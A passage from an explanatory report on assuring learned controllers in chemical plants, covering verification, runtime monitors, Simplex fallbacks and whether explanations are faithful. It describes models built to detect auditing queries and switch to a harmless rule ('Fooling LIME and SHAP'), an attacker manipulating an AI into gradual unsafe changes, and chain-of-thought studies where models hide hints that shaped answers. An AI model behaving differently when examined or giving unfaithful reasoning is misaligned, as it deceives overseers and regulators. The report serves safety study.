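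Aircraft designers face even longer tests. Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) how long it would take to test a system that may fail once in a billion ten-hour missions. Testing one copy would take about ten billion hours, or more than a million years, and testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years. Correcting faults as testing finds them doesn't help enough. In one program they examined, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six faults. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing.

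A fast simulator can avoid part of this problem for slow processes. One that ran 1,000 times faster than the plant could cover 300,000 hours in less than two weeks. The result would depend on whether the simulated hours resembled the real ones, and Ladkin insists that the past and future inputs must have identical distributions, not merely similar ones. He describes software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. The operating records match the new application except that they never contain this combination. In the new application it occurs occasionally, and each time the software stops doing its job.

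Plant start-ups could mislead the reactor's developers in the same way. Suppose the plant starts up four times a year and the cooling model fails every time. The model's true failure rate is then 4 in 8,766 hours, about 46 times the SIL 1 ceiling. But a simulation of only steady production could run for 300,000 hours without a failure.

Dependencies that developers don't know about can also make the evidence unreliable. Ladkin describes a developer who had tried to keep a piece of software from using GPS signals and assured assessors that it didn't use them. When the assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

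Statisticians can reduce the hours of testing needed by adding evidence from outside the tests. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) combines failure-free operation with prior probabilities, including the probability that the software contains no faults at all, and draws the most pessimistic conclusion that fits both. This method suits a short program that somebody has checked line by line, but it is less useful for a learned model, which Wiesbrock expects will always have some errors.

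### Proving what a network can't do

Formal verification replaces a sample of test cases with a proof about every input in a chosen range. A single neuron shows how it starts. Many neural networks use the function relu(x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take a neuron that calculates

h₁ = relu(2a − b), with a between 1 and 2 and b between 0 and 1

h₁ is smallest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 2 × 1 − 1 = 1. It is largest when a is largest and b is smallest, which gives 2 × 2 − 0 = 4. These two calculations show, without any testing, that h₁ lies between 1 and 4 for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range.

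The bounds become loose when a program combines neurons. Let a second neuron calculate h₂ = relu(a − b), which lies between 0 and 2, and let the network's output be h₁ − h₂. If the program uses only the two ranges, it has to allow for the smallest h₁ occurring with the largest h₂, and the reverse, so it places the output between 1 − 2 = −1 and 4 − 0 = 4. But the output is always (2a − b) − (a − b) = a, which lies between 1 and 2. The wider range is correct but less useful, because the program can use it to prove that the output never exceeds 5 but not that it never exceeds 3.

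Verification programs tighten such bounds in two main ways. They can carry formulas in a and b from layer to layer instead of numbers, so that shared terms cancel. They can also split the problem into smaller cases and bound each one separately. With a between 1 and 1.5, the same rough method puts the output between −0.5 and 3, and with a between 1.5 and 2, it puts the output between 0 and 3.5. The output must therefore lie between −0.5 and 3.5, a narrower range than the original −1 to 4, and further splits narrow it more. Splitting soon requires a lot of computation, though. Each neuron can be in its zero part or its positive part, so 300 neurons have up to 2^300 combinations, a number with 91 digits.

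In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues at Stanford University verified neural networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Its developers had replaced a very large table of advice with 45 networks of 300 neurons each. The Stanford program proved, for example, that a network would advise a strong right turn when another aircraft was near and approaching from the left. It also found a counterexample to a property the researchers had expected to hold.

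ACAS Xu is now a routine test problem. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) list it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* among 25 sets of tasks, along with VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million parameters. The number of parameters is a misleading measure of progress, though, because the question may be very narrow. A typical task asks whether a classifier keeps the same answer when the pixels of one picture change slightly. The organisers awarded 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for a wrong one. For larger networks, one entrant could use a statistical method that gives only a probability that the property holds.

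A controller is harder to check because each output changes the process and therefore the next input. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compared four programs on 12 systems with such controllers. In one, a network with five layers of 20 neurons keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead, which suddenly slows down. The programs have to show that the gap stays large enough for the next five seconds, during which the network makes 50 decisions. They do this only for a narrow set of starting conditions, with the following car travelling at between 30 and 30.2 metres a second. Other controllers in the comparison have one layer of 500 neurons, or nine networks of 100 neurons that advise a pilot whether to climb or descend. Sasaki and colleagues say that the programs cannot yet handle the very large networks used in many real applications.

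A valve controller with two inputs could easily be as small as these. Its developers might require the cooling valve to be at least 40% open at 165 °C, whatever flow the meter reports. A verification program would return a counterexample, such as a flow of 10 with the valve only 20% open. It would find this case even though the flow is outside the training range and nobody had mentioned start-ups. The developers would only have to specify that a hot reactor needs cooling and check the meter's whole range, not just flows of 40 to 80.

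That is an advantage over testing on held-back data, but a proof covers only the property that was specified. A property defined only by the cooling model's inputs and outputs cannot include the unreacted material. To include it, the engineers would have to verify the model together with equations for the reactor, and the proof would then be only as accurate as those equations.

### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

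If developers can't prove that a model is safe everywhere, they can try to detect when it has left familiar conditions. The simplest method is a range check. For the cooling model, this would raise an alert whenever the flow was below 40 or above 80.

A range check looks at one input at a time and can miss an unusual combination. Suppose that in the reactor's records the average flow is 60 and the average temperature 150 °C, that typical deviations are 8 and 3 °C, and that the two rise and fall together with a correlation of 0.9. A flow of 44 is two typical deviations below average, and a temperature of 156 °C is two above. Neither reading alone is remarkable, but the two together are, because a low flow normally comes with a low temperature. An out-of-distribution score measures this. One common version, the squared Mahalanobis distance, is

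d² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

where z₁ and z₂ are the two deviations and ρ is the correlation. If both readings are two deviations above average, d² is about 4. If one is two above and the other two below, it is 80. An engineer who set the alert at 10 would catch the second case.

*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (2025) describes a vehicle system that scores whole camera images by applying a statistical test to each of the three colour channels and using the most suspicious result. An alert raises the estimated probability that the vehicle should enter a fallback mode, even if its speed and distance from other vehicles look safe, but doesn't stop the vehicle by itself. Using the most suspicious of the three results makes the test more sensitive but also increases false alarms. If each channel gave a false alarm 5% of the time and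 the channels were independent, at least one would do so 14% of the time.

All these scores measure unfamiliarity, not error. A model may work well slightly outside its records and be wrong in the middle of them. For example, a new catalyst could make the reaction run hotter than the model predicts at a flow of 60 and 150 °C, where d² would still be zero.

Conformal prediction goes further and attaches a guaranteed margin of error to a model's output. Suppose another model forecasts the reactor's temperature five minutes ahead. Its developers take 99 forecasts that they did not use for training and rank the errors from smallest to largest. If the next forecast comes from the same conditions as these, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95% chance of being no larger than the 95th smallest of the old errors. If that 95th error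 is 1.5 °C and the new forecast is 151 °C, the interval is 149.5 to 152.5 °C.

The method works with any model, however opaque, and makes no assumption about the pattern of the errors, but it depends on the new case being like the old ones. In the start-up, all 99 errors come from steady production, so there is no reason to expect the new error to be equally likely to take any place in the ranking. The model might forecast 163 °C, with an interval of 161.5 to 164.5 °C, while the reactor was heading for 173 °C. The interval would be no wider than usual, so it would not warn the operator. A range check has no mathematical guarantee, but it would raise an alert as soon as it read a flow of 10.

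The 95% is also an average over all forecasts. Start-ups might take up 24 hours a year, about 0.3% of the time. Even if the developers added start-ups to their 99 cases in the right proportion, the interval could be wrong during every start-up and still be right 95% of the time overall.

### Handing control to something simpler

Detecting trouble is useful only if something then happens. Runtime assurance combines a runtime monitor with a safe response, so that a system can use a controller nobody fully trusts. The best-known design is the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It works in four steps:

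1. The complex controller, here the learned cooling model, runs the process as long as conditions are acceptable.
2. A monitor measures the process through its own sensors and ignores whatever the complex controller calculates.
3. A switching rule compares the measurements with a boundary. The boundary lies far enough inside the real limit to leave time for a response.
4. When the process reaches the boundary, the rule disconnects the complex controller and connects a simple fallback that engineers have verified. Control returns only after the process has moved well back inside the boundary, so that it doesn't keep switching to and fro.

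For the reactor, the fallback could stop the feed and open the cooling valve fully. It has to do both, because full cooling with the feed still running could slow the reaction so much that more unreacted material built up, ready to react when the vessel warmed again. The fallback wastes product and energy, which is acceptable because it only has to be safe.

The position of the boundary follows from a short calculation. The temperature must stay below 180 °C. The sensor may be wrong by 2 °C, the monitor takes a reading every minute, and full cooling needs three minutes to stop a rise. Before the fallback takes effect, the temperature can therefore climb for four more minutes. If it is now T and rising at r degrees a minute, the monitor should switch when

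T + 2 + 4r ≥ 180

| Minute | Temperature | Rise per minute | T + 2 + 4r | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 165.0 °C | 1.00 °C | 171.0 | Learned model |
| 2 | 167.5 °C | 1.50 °C | 175.5 | Learned model |
| 3 | 169.1 °C | 1.75 °C | 178.1 | Learned model |
| 4 | 171.0 °C | 2.00 °C | 181.0 | Fallback |

If the temperature keeps rising at 2 °C a minute for the three minutes that cooling needs, it reaches 177 °C, or 179 °C if the sensor was reading 2 °C too low, so the reactor stays below its limit. The monitor used no information about start-ups, unreacted material or the reasons for the learned model's decision. With an added range check on flow, the same monitor would have switched to the fallback at minute 0.

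The design also makes the learned model much easier to maintain. The safety argument depends on the monitor, the rule and the fallback, so engineers can retrain or replace the model without proving anything new about it, as long as the other parts stay the same. But they must show that the fallback works from every point on the boundary, which is practical when there are only two actions and a few equations.

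The valve movements that puzzled the Yokkaichi operators were within the limits set for the model. Runtime assurance can keep such movements safe, but it doesn't make them less surprising to operators.

### Hazards that nobody listed

An obvious weakness of monitors and limits is that the person who chooses what to monitor may leave out something that matters in a condition they didn't consider. EHS Today describes a 2018 accident at a New Jersey warehouse, where a robot punctured a can of bear repellent. The chemicals spread across the floor. More than 50 workers needed treatment at the site, and 24 went to hospital. The robot had done what its designers intended. Limits on its speed and its distance from people would have made no difference, because its safety system did not cover what it carried.

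Koelemij's position offers a reply, because a runaway reaction can end the same way whether it starts with an operator's mistake, a software defect, a manipulated optimiser or a decision by an AI system. Safety depends on whether the process stays within its safe operating range, so an engineer can set a temperature limit without predicting what might cause a breach. The reactor's monitor responded to a start-up that nobody had considered, because it measured temperature, which any cause of overheating has to raise.

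This means engineers no longer need to list every situation that could lead to harm, which they could never finish doing, but they still need to list the ways harm can occur. For a pressure vessel, that list is fairly short (overheating, excess pressure, overfilling, leaks and a few more), and engineers can check it against decades of accidents. The list for a warehouse is longer because the stock changes every week and almost anything on the shelves could burst, burn or fall. A gas detector would have responded to the repellent no matter what had punctured the can, but someone would first have had to recognise airborne chemicals as a danger there.

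Designers of self-driving cars may know which harm to prevent but have no instrument to detect it. Cruise knew that a car must not drag a person, but its car had no sensor that directly measured whether someone was underneath it.

A limit on a physical quantity also relies on assumptions about how fast that quantity can change. The reactor calculation assumes that the temperature rise doesn't speed up much in the last few minutes. With a new catalyst, the rate might increase from 2 to 5 °C a minute after the monitor switched at 171 °C. Three minutes at 5 °C a minute would take the reactor to 186 °C, even though the monitor, the rule and the fallback all worked as designed. Engineers can allow for this by moving the boundary further from the limit, but they have to decide how much faster a reaction might be than any on record.

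Plants often suspend some automatic trips during start-up, because a trip for low flow or low pressure would otherwise prevent the plant from starting. Start-up can therefore have the fewest protections in force as well as the fewest records for a learned model to draw on. A temperature limit can usually stay in force during start-up, which is one reason to prefer limits on the dangerous quantity itself.

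Attackers could exploit whatever the limits allow. Koelemij warns that someone who had manipulated an AI system might change settings gradually, in steps that each look reasonable, until the plant had little margin left. A limit on temperature would catch this where a limit on step size would not, but only if the attacker could not reach the temperature sensor. He therefore wants the protective functions physically and logically separate from everything the AI can influence.

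### False trips and processes that can't simply stop

Every barrier that acts automatically will sometimes act when it isn't needed. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, describe a reactor whose temperature sensor briefly gives a false high reading. The safety function opens a relief valve and starts emergency cooling, although the reaction is proceeding normally.

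Rare errors add up when a monitor takes a reading every minute, or 525,600 times a year. If one reading in 10,000 is falsely high, the plant gets about 53 false trips a year. If a real emergency occurs once in ten years, there are more than 500 false trips for every real one, and operators will soon want to switch the monitor off. Plants commonly install three sensors and act only when at least two agree. If the sensors err independently, the chance of a false trip at each reading falls to about 3 in 100 million, or one false trip in 63 years. This arrangement doesn't help when all three sensors err for the same reason, such as a shared power supply.

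Running three copies of an out-of-distribution score would not prevent false alarms caused by harmless novelty, because all three would flag the same inputs. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also makes the monitor miss more real problems. Learned monitors are therefore easier to justify for calling an engineer or switching to a fallback controller than for shutting down a plant.

False trips can be dangerous as well as expensive. The plant has to start up again after a shutdown, and startup is the condition operators are least familiar with, so a monitor that trips too readily makes them go through it more often. Where the process can keep running on a fallback controller, switching to it avoids the shutdown, which is another reason to have one between the learned model and the emergency shutdown.

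All these measures assume there is a safe condition to switch to. Agrell notes that designers of autonomous and remotely operated ships already require one in case important functions fail. A ship in open water may be able to stop and wait, but one in a narrow channel with a strong current may have to keep moving under control. According to EHS Today, a wheeled warehouse robot that loses power stops where it is, but a humanoid robot weighing up to 150 pounds falls over, perhaps onto a worker or across an exit. For the humanoid, the usual response of cutting the power therefore creates a hazard.

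Designers can sometimes create a safe condition. They could give the humanoid a reserve battery and have it sit down when the main one fails, or fit the reactor with a tank of a chemical that stops the reaction. Where they can't, the fallback has to keep controlling the process, perhaps for hours, in conditions where it may be as untested as the learned model was. If the fallback uses simple equations, its behaviour is usually easier to predict, but it may still be wrong. The operator may then have to choose between two controllers that disagree, with no shutdown available, and can't use a temperature limit to decide which one to trust.

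## Whether explanations report what the model did

An operator choosing between two controllers that disagree could compare their stated reasons, but this would help only if those were the real reasons. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what produced the output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation. In the reactor example, it would be plausible but unfaithful to say that the valve responded to the temperature. It is faithful to say that the valve closed because the flow was low, even though closing it was a mistake.

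Jacovi and Goldberg argue that nobody can judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, since people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need one. By that standard, some evidence for explanation methods measures plausibility instead. The scores for Hierarchical Causal Abduction, for instance, came from comparing its explanations with answers people had written. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when a model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

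### Testing an explanation against the model

A neural network keeps no separate record of its reasons that a tester could compare with an explanation. Researchers therefore derive predictions from the explanation and check them on the model. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives an exact definition along these lines. An attribution is faithful, for a chosen set of changes to the input and a chosen tolerance, if it meets two conditions:

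- **Agreement:** it predicts the effect of each change on the output to within the tolerance.
- **Validity:** the model's training prepared it for inputs changed in this way.

The most common tests remove some of the model's inputs and measure how far the output moves. Comprehensiveness is the change when a tester removes the inputs that an explanation names as important, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the change when the tester removes all the others, and it should be small. In the reactor's start-up, the cooling valve is at 20%. Removing the flow by setting it back to normal moves the valve to 60%, while doing the same to the temperature moves it only to 15%. An explanation that names the flow therefore does well on both tests, with a change of 40 points on the first and 5 on the second. One that names the temperature does badly on both.

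A stricter test checks the size of each effect. SHAP gave the temperature +7.5 points and the flow −37.5. Multiplying LIME's slopes by the distance from normal operation gives +4.5 for the temperature and −40 for the flow.

| Inputs put back to normal | Actual change in the valve | Predicted from SHAP | Predicted from LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | −5 | −7.5 | −4.5 |
| Flow | +40 | +37.5 | +40 |
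| Both | +30 | +30 | +35.5 |

Testers will find LIME more faithful if they change one input at a time and SHAP more faithful if they change both together. SHAP has no error in the last row because its shares always add up to the whole difference. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that methods with this property pass such a test trivially. With a tolerance of 3 points, SHAP satisfies agreement in all three rows and LIME in two. Neither satisfies validity, because the training data did not include a flow of 10.

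In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) proved that this kind of reversal can occur between sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a measure based on squared errors, with different measures ranking the same two explanations in opposite orders. They don't conclude that two of the three must be wrong. "Accurately reflects the model" doesn't specify which changes to try, what counts as a good prediction or how to combine the results, so the tester has to justify those choices by the purpose of the explanation. For example, an operator who asks why the valve has moved since normal running is asking about both changes together, which the last row of the table covers.

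The tester also has to choose what replaces a removed input. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice strongly affects which explanation method ranks best. Deletion tests are also hard to interpret on sensor records. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) cites a comparison of 16 ways of altering time series in which, for most datasets, none changed the predicted class of more than 60% of samples. One likely reason is that neighbouring readings are nearly equal, so the readings that remain still carry the information that was removed. An explanation may therefore fail a deletion test because the data are redundant, even if it correctly identifies the inputs the model used.

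### How the popular methods have scored

Another way to test an explanation method is to destroy what the model has learned and see whether the explanation changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this with maps that shade the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered to a classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input. The simplest maps, which shade each pixel by its effect on the output, changed as they should. Maps made by guided backpropagation stayed the same no matter how many layers the researchers randomized.

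In another experiment, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, so the networks could only memorise individual pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of each picture. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. Anyone checking these maps by eye would probably have approved them.

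*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the test's result depends on the pictures used. When pictures contained several objects but only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. The original failure therefore doesn't rule the method out for every use, but it does show that a stable, convincing explanation can be almost independent of the model it is supposed to explain.

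The cleanest test uses a model whose logic the tester already knows. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built models to deceive these two explanation methods. One model, built on records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, used race alone to predict who was high-risk. LIME and SHAP query a model on altered copies of a case, many of which look unlike any real record. The researchers trained a detector to recognise such copies, and whenever it flagged one, the model switched to a harmless rule based on a meaningless extra input.

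The model still judged real defendants by race, but LIME ranked the meaningless input first in every test case. SHAP was somewhat harder to deceive. It ranked the meaningless input first in 84% of cases, and when the harmless rule used two meaningless inputs, race lost first place in only 67%. The version built to deceive SHAP also matched the original model on only 91% of real cases, because its detector sometimes mistook a real defendant for a copy. A company that lets a regulator or customer query its model, but not inspect it, could use the same method.

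Even when a model isn't built to mislead them, explanation methods often disagree. Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), and 21 said they had often seen methods explain the same prediction differently. The paper also compares six methods on four datasets. For a neural network with only seven inputs, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly opposite orders in several cases. On news articles, where each word is an input, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top words. But LIME and SHAP agreed closely on images when both worked with large patches instead of single pixels.

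Disagreement between two methods doesn't reveal which is wrong, and the valve table shows that they can differ because they measure different things. In practice, users don't know how to choose between them. When Krishna and colleagues showed people conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses people relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or said they had no way of deciding.

Recent tests still find only a modest match between explanations and what the model did. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP's rankings of 116 internal features of a language model with the measured effects of changing those features directly. The correlation was 0.26 to 0.28, which accounts for less than a tenth of the variation. SHAP also did not reliably identify whether a feature pushed the output up or down. It probably does better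 on a plant model with 20 named sensors, which is easier to explain than the inside of a language model.

### Explanations outside the operating domain

The unrealistic inputs that Slack and colleagues exploited can also distort explanations of models that were not built to deceive. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) gives the example of a census model that receives a record of a person who has never married and is also a husband. The equivalent in a plant would be full flow through a closed feed valve. The explanation is still calculated partly from the model's outputs for such impossible cases.

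*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* measured how much such outputs can distort explanations. The experiment changed a model's outputs only for input combinations absent from the data, so the model's behaviour on realistic cases stayed the same. The usual Shapley calculation then ranked the wrong input first for more than half of the data points. Frye and colleagues had proposed filling in missing inputs from matching records. Even with the unaltered model, this method ranked the wrong input first for more than 30% of points, because it shares credit among inputs that rise and fall together, as flows, pressures and levels in a plant usually do. A variant of the Shapley calculation that ignores combinations far from the data made this mistake for only 4%.

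During the reactor's start-up, counterfactuals are still true statements about the model, but neither this variant nor Frye and colleagues' method has nearby records to use.

Time series researchers report the same weakness. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) found that many current explanation methods are sensitive to shifts in the data, and that most were designed only for inputs like those in training. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) measured how far altered series lie from real ones and reduced that distance by generating more realistic alterations. This method doesn't help during a plant start-up that isn't represented in the original data.

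Ozechi (2026), in *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?*, tracked explanations as the inputs to a fraud detector gradually changed. For each card payment, he replaced the five inputs that the explanation ranked highest with their typical values and measured how much the detector's score moved. For a detector that was never retrained, the average movement fell by 9.1% between the first and last of four periods. Across all the detectors he tried, it fell by 3.5% to 10.7%. The rankings stayed fairly stable, so checking only their stability would have missed the decline.

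The decline is small, and part of it may not be a loss of faithfulness. By the last period, the explanations spread importance over slightly more inputs, which would reduce the effect of replacing any five even if the ranking were just as accurate. The detector's performance declined faster, with a standard accuracy score falling from 0.27 to 0.20. Ozechi also applied the old detector's explanations to retrained detectors and found them only 72% to 77% as effective as new explanations. A plant that updates its model should therefore also update any explanations that engineers have stored or turned into operating instructions.

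Gradual drift in card payments is a much milder change than a plant start-up, so the study provides little evidence about sudden conditions that nobody considered. If the catalyst is new but the readings are ordinary, an explanation could be as faithful to the model as usual even though the model's action was wrong.

### Reasons that language models state themselves

A language model can also give reasons for its own decisions, such as why it advised an operator to cut the feed. Many current models write out a series of reasoning steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model produces these steps in the same way as any other text, even though they read like a record of the decision.

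In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested how often models' stated reasoning mentions something that influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a claim that a professor favours one option. If a model switches to the hinted option, the hint almost certainly played a part, so faithful reasoning should mention it. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The unfaithful reasoning was longer on average, so length does not indicate faithfulness.

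Both models date from early 2025. Young repeated the experiment with 12 models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate at which a model's reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. The rate was lowest (35.5%) for hints that pointed to the model's own earlier answer. These measurements are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

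Operators may see only the final answer and not the reasoning before it. A companion study, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), searched both the reasoning and the answer for words related to the hint.

| Where the hint appears | Share of 10,506 cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

One of the models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, never mentioned the hint in its answers but mentioned it in its reasoning in 93% of cases. These figures are approximate because the words used to detect mentions included "source", "pattern" and "evaluation", which can appear for other reasons. They still suggest that an operator's screen or an incident log should include the model's reasoning as well as its answer.

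*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a case in which a model's written reasoning was misleading as well as incomplete. The model was given a trigonometry problem with a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from 4 to an intermediate value of 0.8, but its written steps presented a forward calculation ending in 4. The paper also mentions an objection that such tests can overstate unfaithfulness.

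A model given a hint doesn't need to reason, because it can copy the answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to do the task. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) likewise links the influence of written reasoning to the difficulty of the problem. On this evidence, the written reasoning in a ten-step fault diagnosis deserves more trust than a paragraph justifying a quick recommendation. But a model that needs its written steps can still leave out something that influenced its answer. Young cites an experiment on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

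### Looking inside the model

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which internal parts of a model produce its behaviour. Researchers record activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers, and change some of them to see how the model's behaviour changes. One common tool, the sparse autoencoder, is a second network that rewrites activations as a short list of features, ideally ones that people can name. This approach doesn't rely on explanations the model generates about itself, and changing an activation can show whether it causes a particular behaviour.

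Studying the neurons of a vision model led researchers to a failure they could then cause deliberately. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) cites the 2021 discovery by OpenAI researchers of neurons that respond to the same concept in pictures and in words. When those researchers stuck a handwritten label reading "iPod" on an apple, the model identified the apple as an iPod. A plant that reads gauges by camera could use such a finding to keep written labels out of the camera's view.

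*Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models* (2025) notes that robotics has had less of this work. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) studied models that turn camera images and spoken or written commands into robot movements. They recorded a model's activations during one task and inserted them while the robot faced a different scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, the robot repeated the movements of the first task. On a real arm, the technique redirected the movement in 26 of 26 trials in one orientation and 18 of 26 in another, while random changes never redirected it.

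Grant and colleagues therefore found activations that control the movement. They use the result to explain why such robots fail when their surroundings change, but other researchers' tests were already showing those failures. In *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) linked internal features to events in a robot's motion and used those features to alter its behaviour. How well this worked varied with the model and the layer, and strong changes exposed limits to the method's safety. They recommend the method as a starting point, not a finished tool for high-stakes use.

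The most direct test of whether these tools help predict behaviour was done on language models. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) collected thousands of unexpected responses and investigated them by editing the prompts. For example, Google's Gemma 3 misreported the range of a small program's output in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the program's variables "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the error in 1 of 30.

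They then asked another model, Claude Opus 4.8, to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour, first from the conversation alone and then with each of three tools that read the first model's activations. None of the tools improved its predictions, and the result was the same with predictors from OpenAI and Google. The tools usually detected both the edited detail and the behaviour, but rarely the link between them. One tool describes activations in ordinary language, and its descriptions identified the detail as the cause of the behaviour for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

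The tools could only read activations, because changing activations would have come close to running the experiment that the predictor had to forecast. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools had helped uncover quirks that researchers had planted through extra training. Karvonen and colleagues also trained a model to predict how edits would affect its own behaviour, and this ability carried over to new kinds of prompts. Their results favour training a model directly to predict over reading its internals, at least for these tools.

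Internal explanations also have difficulty with unfamiliar conditions. A sparse autoencoder learns its features from a network's activations on ordinary inputs. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that unfamiliar inputs can produce combinations of activations that these features represent poorly, which generally makes explanations less faithful. For the cooling model, features learned from steady production might describe a start-up only in terms of steady production.

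### How faithful an explanation has to be

Jacovi and Goldberg think researchers have put too much effort into showing that methods are unfaithful. Like Rudin, they accept that an explanation will always differ from the model on some input. But they conclude that researchers should measure how faithful a method is for a particular model, task and range of inputs, and decide whether it is faithful enough. They also insist that readable models pass the same tests, because researchers once assumed that certain neural networks explained themselves, and later work cast doubt on that assumption. A short decision tree that directly controls a valve should pass easily.

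Other defenders point out that an imperfect explanation can still be useful. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) reports experiments in which changes in a model's attributions revealed a shift in its inputs better than the best alternative method. An engineer could use such a change as a warning without believing any single explanation. But it can't show whether the model's predictions have become worse, since that requires knowing the right answers. Some researchers similarly argue that a model's written reasoning can help people detect dangerous behaviour even if it doesn't describe every influence on the answer.

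These replies are persuasive for steady production, where engineers can measure faithfulness on thousands of familiar cases. They don't show whether a method remains good enough outside the operating domain. Testing this is easier than testing safety, because faithfulness concerns only the model. Engineers can do it without an accurate simulation of a runaway reaction, using a copy of the controller and a wide range of readings, including combinations that no plant record contains.

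For each reading, the explanation would have to yield predictions of how the controller would respond if particular inputs changed. The testers would choose those changes in advance to match what operators ask, and set a tolerance, such as 3 points of valve opening. As in the experiment by Karvonen and colleagues, they would compare these predictions with those of a forecaster who had no explanation and saw only the controller's past behaviour. If the explanations helped as much at a flow of 10 as at 60, the main technical objection to showing them during a start-up would no longer hold. If they helped only between 40 and 80, then outside that range the display should replace them with a warning that the model is in unfamiliar conditions.

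## Whether explanations help operators foresee and correct errors

Even a perfectly faithful explanation of the cooling valve's movement would not help an operator who misread it, ignored it or took it as proof that the model was right. Only experiments with people can show how often this happens. Many such experiments have compared people who received explanations with people who saw only a system's output, but they have measured at least four different outcomes.

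| Outcome | What it would mean for the cooling valve |
|---|---|
| Prediction | The operator can say in advance that the model will close the valve to 20% |
| Error detection | The operator sees that 20% is wrong, and leaves correct movements alone |
| Decision quality | Valve settings are better on average over the year |
| Trust | The operator feels confident in the model |

Prediction and error detection matter for unexpected decisions because an operator who can predict an action isn't surprised by it, and one who is surprised has to judge whether the action is wrong. Average decision quality depends mostly on decisions made during steady production, so explanations could raise the average by slightly improving thousands of routine decisions, even if they made the response to one start-up much worse.

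Trust in a system is useful only if the system is reliable. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. That would be a bad result if people also trusted wrong outputs more. Irlenbusch (2026), in *Human Trust in AI*, argues for calibrated reliance, because people both neglect useful AI and rely too heavily on deficient systems.

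### Predicting what a model will do

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested how well 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics could predict a model's outputs. In one test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the new cases again. In the other test, they saw an input and its output, then predicted the model's output for an altered version of that input. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong outputs, so students could not succeed just by working out the correct answer.

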